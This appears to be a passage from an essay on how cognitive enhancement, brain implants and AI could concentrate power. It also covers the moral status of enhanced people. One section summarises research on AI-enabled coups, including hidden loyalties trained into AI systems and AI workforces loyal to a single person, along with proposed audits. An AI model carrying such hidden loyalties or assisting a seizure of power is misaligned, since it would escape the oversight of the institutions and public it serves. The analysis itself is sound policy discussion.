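Sparrow guesses that people now spend 20 or 30 years at the height of their powers relative to others. What he calls an "enhanced rat race" would shrink this to two or three years in their early twenties, followed by a long decline as younger and better-enhanced people took the good positions. Each person would have a reason to enhance, because those who refused would fall behind immediately. Yet everyone might prefer a world in which nobody had the choice. Sparrow therefore thinks it might be reasonable to prohibit enhancements that people can't update.

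Sparrow's argument relies on the assumption that enhancements will improve about as fast as consumer electronics, so that they look clunky after five years and may not work at all after ten. He accepts that if they took decades to improve, obsolescence would be no worse than ordinary ageing. The philosopher Julian Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, calls the assumption of rapid progress in gene editing an empirical speculation and notes that others dispute it. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees with Sparrow that rapid obsolescence is a real problem, but points out that it doesn't amount to a case against enhancement all things considered.

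Genetic selection is currently improving far too slowly to cause a rat race. If better genetic scores added half a point to the gain from selection every year, a child conceived five years after her brother would be 2.5 points ahead of him on average. Nobody would notice this difference, because siblings already differ by much more.

If Sparrow were right about the speed of progress, Silver's hereditary class would be less secure. With quality rising and prices falling, a clerk's child born in 2050 might have better enhancements than a banker's child born in 2040. The banker's child could still spend the family's money on the next generation, but then the class would owe its position more to inherited wealth than to inherited genes.

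### What a modest gain does at the top

If power goes to exceptional people, a small group with a moderate advantage could end up with a lot of it. In a hypothetical city of one million adults, 10,000 (1 per cent) receive an enhancement that raises some normally distributed trait by one standard deviation, which for IQ would be 15 points. Without the enhancement, about 1,350 people would score more than three standard deviations above the average. With it, about 1,336 unenhanced and 228 enhanced people would score that far above the original average, so the enhanced 1 per cent would make up about 15 per cent of the top group. If the gain were two standard deviations, about 1,587 enhanced people would score above that threshold, and they would make up about 54 per cent of the group.

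In general, if a fraction f of people gain g standard deviations, their share of everyone above a threshold t is:

share = f × P(Z > t − g) ÷ [f × P(Z > t − g) + (1 − f) × P(Z > t)]

P(Z > t) is the chance that a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 exceeds t. The table gives the results when 1 per cent of people are enhanced. Its first two rows use the estimates for choosing the best of ten embryos.

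| Gain | Share of those above 2 standard deviations | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (2.4 IQ points) | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.47 (7.1 IQ points, from the accuracy Nucleus claims) | 2.7% | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| 1 | 6.6% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 18% | 54% | 88% |

The enhanced group's share of the people selected rises with the selection threshold, so the effect is greatest where a society picks only a handful of people. But current embryo selection would hardly change who is at the top. Gains of one or two standard deviations would need something like iterated selection or an implant that nobody has built.

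The calculation assumes that the trait stays normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, and that the enhanced are a random sample, which they probably wouldn't be. If they would have averaged half a standard deviation above the mean without enhancement, a gain of one standard deviation would raise their share of the places above three standard deviations from about 4 per cent to about a third.

 

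The most doubtful assumption is that the people who rank highest on the trait hold the most power, because power also depends on money, family, charm, ambition and luck. If the trait correlated with power at 0.3, a gain of one standard deviation in the trait would raise a person's power by only 0.3 standard deviations. The enhanced 1 per cent would then hold about 2.5 per cent of the most powerful positions, or about 6 per cent if the gain were two standard deviations. Both shares are larger than 1 per cent, but far too small to make the enhanced the ruling class that Silver describes. Enhancement would probably matter more in fields such as mathematics, where results depend closely on ability, than in politics.

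### Who can get enhancement in 2026

Nobody can yet buy a large enhancement, so present access matters mainly as a sign of who might get one first.

| Technology | Who can get it | Price | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo scores for intelligence | Couples using IVF, mostly through American companies | About $6,000 to $50,000, plus IVF | The couple |
| Implanted BCI | Mostly trial participants with serious disabilities | Usually no market price | The company or institution running the trial |
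| Editing an embryo for a birth | Nobody lawfully in the United States, Britain or China | None | Nobody |
| AI chatbot | Most people with internet access | Free, or from about $20 a month | The user or an employer |

Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025 at $5,999. For a couple who already need IVF, that is about $2,500 per IQ point on the modest estimate, or about $850 on the company's own. A fertile couple would also have to pay for IVF, which at $20,000 a cycle would raise the price per point to roughly $10,800 or $3,700. IVF accounts for less than 3 per cent of American births, so the need for it limits access at least as much as the price of the test does. Governments can widen access by funding IVF, as Israel's public health system does until a woman has two children.

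Evidence from Britain gives some support to Silver's view of national bans. British clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by a score for intelligence. But in December 2025 the Guardian reported that couples were asking clinics for their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in the United States, which charged $50,000 to assess any number of embryos. The rule therefore keeps such scores from most couples, but rich and determined couples can still get them.

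Implants have gone to patients before wealthy customers. Public insurers in many rich countries pay for cochlear implants, and they might pay for BCIs that restore speech or movement. In 2025 the Chinese province of Hubei set the price of BCI implant surgery at 6,552 yuan (about $900), excluding the device. But insurers rarely pay to enhance healthy people, so access could become less equal if implants ever move from restoring abilities to enhancing them.

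### Unequal control of AI

Control of AI is a more urgent source of unequal power, because it requires no surgery and no wait for children to grow up. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. Leaders have always needed many people to cooperate with them, and soldiers and officials can refuse. AI systems that replace those people would remove this check. The paper describes three ways it could happen:

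1. A head of state or company builds a workforce of AI systems that are loyal to one person and not to the law.
2. Somebody trains hidden loyalties into AI systems, which other institutions then adopt without knowing.
3. A few people have sole access to systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design, persuasion or hacking.

A coup with fewer human helpers is also easier to keep secret. If each helper has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing the plot, it stays secret about 90 per cent of the time with ten helpers and almost never with 1,000.

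Enhancement doesn't reduce a plotter's need for helpers the way AI could. A general with an IQ of 200 might plan a better coup, but unlike a general with a loyal robot army, he would still have to persuade soldiers to fire. Unequal enhancement by itself is therefore a smaller danger to free government than unequal control of AI, at least while the enhanced are few and depend on everyone else.

Enhancement could help check the power of those who control AI, especially if it were widespread. Auditors with better memories and quicker judgement might be more likely to discover a hidden loyalty in an AI system, and enhanced workers might remain useful for longer, which would preserve their power to strike. But companies and governments that control the strongest AI would be well placed to get the best enhancements first, and an enhanced leader could supervise a large AI workforce with fewer human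 assistants. An enhancement that only a few can afford seems more likely to add to the power of those who already control AI than to limit it.

AI leaders disagree about how widely to distribute control of the technology. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) describes one faction, whose leaders include Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, as wanting individuals to hold power, and another, led by Anthropic, as favouring centralisation to keep advanced AI from authoritarian rulers. The commentator Dean Ball is closer to the individualists. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, he expects everyone to have the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a hundred-person company, then a thousand-person one. These powers should seem less extraordinary once everyone has them, because each person's ambitions will compete with everyone else's.

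That holds only if people have similar amounts of AI. Suppose 1,000 people each spend $20 a month on AI systems and one firm spends $2 million a month. At the same prices, the firm gets 100 times as much AI as all of them combined. Giving everyone an account or an implant would not change this inequality. Davidson and colleagues suggest more direct protections, including rules that stop AI systems from helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties and shared access to powerful capabilities. These protections could begin before anyone has a useful cognitive implant.

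### Implants that somebody else controls

An implant can also give power to the company that maintains it. Sparrow imagines someone who never learns to read because a neural implant gives her direct access to the Internet. If the manufacturer goes out of business and she can't get batteries, she is worse off than if she had never had the implant. The patients whose retinal implants lost support faced a similar problem, though they hadn't given up a working ability to get the device.

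A company that stays in business could exploit the same dependence. Suppose a woman would earn $50,000 a year without an implant and earns $80,000 with one. If she could always go back to her old way of working, she would pay at most $30,000 a year to keep the implant. But if after years of reliance she could earn only $20,000 without it, the company could charge up to $60,000. She would keep $20,000, less than half of what she would have earned had she never enhanced. Competition between companies would help only if she could switch, and switching may require another brain operation. Rules that made companies publish their technical standards or keep supporting old devices would probably protect her better.

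Existing laws deal mostly with brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American maker of brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. The protection can be narrow. Colorado's law covers neural data only if somebody uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person. UNESCO's member states adopted a broader but nonbinding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025.

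Such laws may stop a company from selling a recording of its user's moods, but they do little to stop it from raising its prices or dropping support. Their drafters also gave little thought to devices that change what a user thinks. Ball also asks what police and courts could demand. A search warrant for the data from an implant might expose thoughts a person never meant to share, unlike a warrant for their letters, which covers only what they chose to write down.

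A less scrupulous government might not ask for a warrant. *The Borg are coming*, an undated forum comment, points out that whoever designs and installs an implant decides where it reads and writes, and under what conditions. The commenter imagines a dictator turning prisoners into obedient "mind-slaves" who can't think forbidden thoughts, and considers the technology "not actually all that technologically far off". That estimate looks wrong, because present implants can't write or delete opinions.

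A dictator might not need anything so precise. Many dictators fall because generals, ministers or bodyguards turn against them, so a device that reliably detected disloyalty in a few hundred people could be enough. If a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, its chance of lasting a century is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If monitoring cut the yearly risk to 0.5 per cent, the chance of lasting a century would rise to about 61 per cent. Reliable detection doesn't exist either, and phones, cameras and AI already give dictators much of what they want without surgery. Brain implants therefore seem to add modestly to the risk of lasting dictatorship for now, but the danger would be hard to undo if it were discovered late, because the people best placed to remove the dictator would already have the implants.

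### Whether anyone could refuse

Other people's choices could leave someone no alternative to enhancement, even if no dictator or company forces it on them. Fukuyama asked whether anyone could avoid following once some people moved ahead. Ball, who is much more hopeful about merging, shares the concern. He hopes people will be able to opt out for medical, family, religious or other personal reasons, but writes that this "is the thing that worries me most". He expects people who merge to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so".

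Ball sees merging as a matter of individual liberty and is deeply sceptical of regulation, especially early on. He nevertheless concludes that markets alone will probably not protect people who refuse to merge, and that some kind of government intervention, which he doesn't specify, will eventually be necessary.

A ban on compulsory implants would not remove all the pressure on workers to get them. Wisconsin passed such a ban in 2006, which forbids anyone to require another person to have a microchip implanted. A law like this would stop a bank from ordering its analysts to have brain surgery. But the bank could still promote whoever produced the best reports, and if those were always the analysts with implants, the others would feel pressure to get them too. To remove that pressure, a government would have to restrict how much employers could reward enhanced performance, which would also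 give up some of the benefits that Buchanan hopes for.

Protecting a decent life for people who refuse enhancement may be more practical than protecting their chance of winning every competition. A government could guarantee them an income, medical care, and a way to vote, bank and deal with officials without an implant. The Amish in North America live without much modern technology and have kept their communities going, partly because the law exempts them from some general requirements. They also depend on the surrounding society to tolerate them and defend the country. People who refused enhancement would depend on others in the same way, and would need that tolerance to last much longer.

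### Whether enhanced people would count for more

Tolerance might be harder to maintain if enhanced people came to believe they mattered more. Buchanan (2009) takes up this question in *Moral status and Human Enhancement*. Agar (2012) sets out and rejects Buchanan's view in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*.

Buchanan says a being has moral standing if it counts morally in its own right. Moral status is comparative, so one being with standing may count for more than another. Most people think a person has higher status than a sheep. On the view Buchanan discusses, persons have higher status because they can reason about what to do and hold one another accountable. He treats this capacity as a threshold, so anyone who has it is a person, and reasoning better doesn't raise their status. A brilliant judge doesn't have a stronger right to life than a forgetful plumber. If enhancement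 made the judge ten times better at reasoning, the judge would presumably be an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with higher status.

Agar thinks there could be such beings, which he calls post-persons. He distinguishes a *strong* threshold, above which no improvement matters, from a *weak* one, above which moderate improvements don't matter but very large ones might. A weak threshold is like the one for entering intermediate Spanish at a language school that also has introductory and advanced classes. Students in the intermediate class can differ a good deal in ability, but one who improves enough moves up. The equality of all existing people is consistent with either kind of threshold, because they might all be in the same class.

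Agar follows the philosopher Jeff McMahan in denying that people have absolute protection against being sacrificed. If they did, it would be hard to see what higher status could add. McMahan thinks it could be right to sacrifice a few innocent people in an extreme emergency, for example to stop a nuclear reactor from destroying a town. If so, protection comes in degrees, and post-persons could have more of it than we do.

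Buchanan also objects that nobody has described what would qualify a being for higher status. Agar replies that we should expect this. If the qualification is a way of reasoning that we lack, we can't properly understand it, and if we did understand it we would qualify. He therefore argues indirectly:

1. We already recognise three levels of status. Rocks have none, sentient animals such as sheep have some, and persons have more.
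2. The capacity for practical reasoning has no known upper limit.
3. It would be surprising if no further level existed anywhere in that unlimited range.
4. Beings who reason much better than we do would therefore probably recognise a higher level, and we should defer to their judgement, as weaker students of mathematics defer to stronger ones.

Three levels of moral status are thin evidence for a fourth, as Agar partly admits. The existing levels also seem to mark new kinds of capacity, not just more of an old one. Sheep, unlike rocks, can suffer, and people, unlike sheep, can make and answer moral claims. A greater ability to reason wouldn't obviously create another such difference. Deferring to the enhanced is also a problem because they would stand to gain from their own judgment. Agar limits his argument to sincere judges, but many aristocrats have sincerely believed in their own superiority.

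Agar argues that post-persons, who would have higher moral status than we do, might be entitled to use ordinary people in medical research as we use monkeys. We don't allow doctors to experiment on a person against her will, even if the results would greatly benefit others. This could be because she can reason, or because nobody involved has higher status than she does. If the second explanation is right, creating post-persons would remove her protection. Agar prefers the second explanation because we already sacrifice lower beings for higher ones, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or test treatments on monkeys.

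The first explanation seems better. If aliens who reasoned far better than we do landed tomorrow, it still wouldn't be acceptable to experiment on your neighbour. The examples don't help much either, since carrots feel nothing and many people think the experiments on monkeys are wrong.

Agar concludes that we should avoid creating post-persons, not that we should submit to them. He argues that their needs would take priority over ours if they existed, but that we have no duty to them to bring them into existence. He compares this to climate change, where a moderate chance of a sufficiently bad outcome is enough reason to act. His argument is a reason for caution about radical enhancement, but doesn't apply to a gain of a few IQ points. If it worked, it would also apply to AI systems with the relevant capacities, so refusing to enhance people wouldn't be enough to ensure that ordinary people's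 needs came first.

Unenhanced people could be excluded even if they kept equal moral status. Sparrow, drawing on Buchanan, observes that people can have a legitimate interest in excluding those who lack the necessary abilities from a shared activity. Adults who want a good game of bridge may leave out a young child without thinking that the child matters less. An enhanced majority might redesign contracts, jobs and elections to suit its own abilities, then decide that everyone else needed a guardian to take part, while still accepting everything Buchanan says about moral status.
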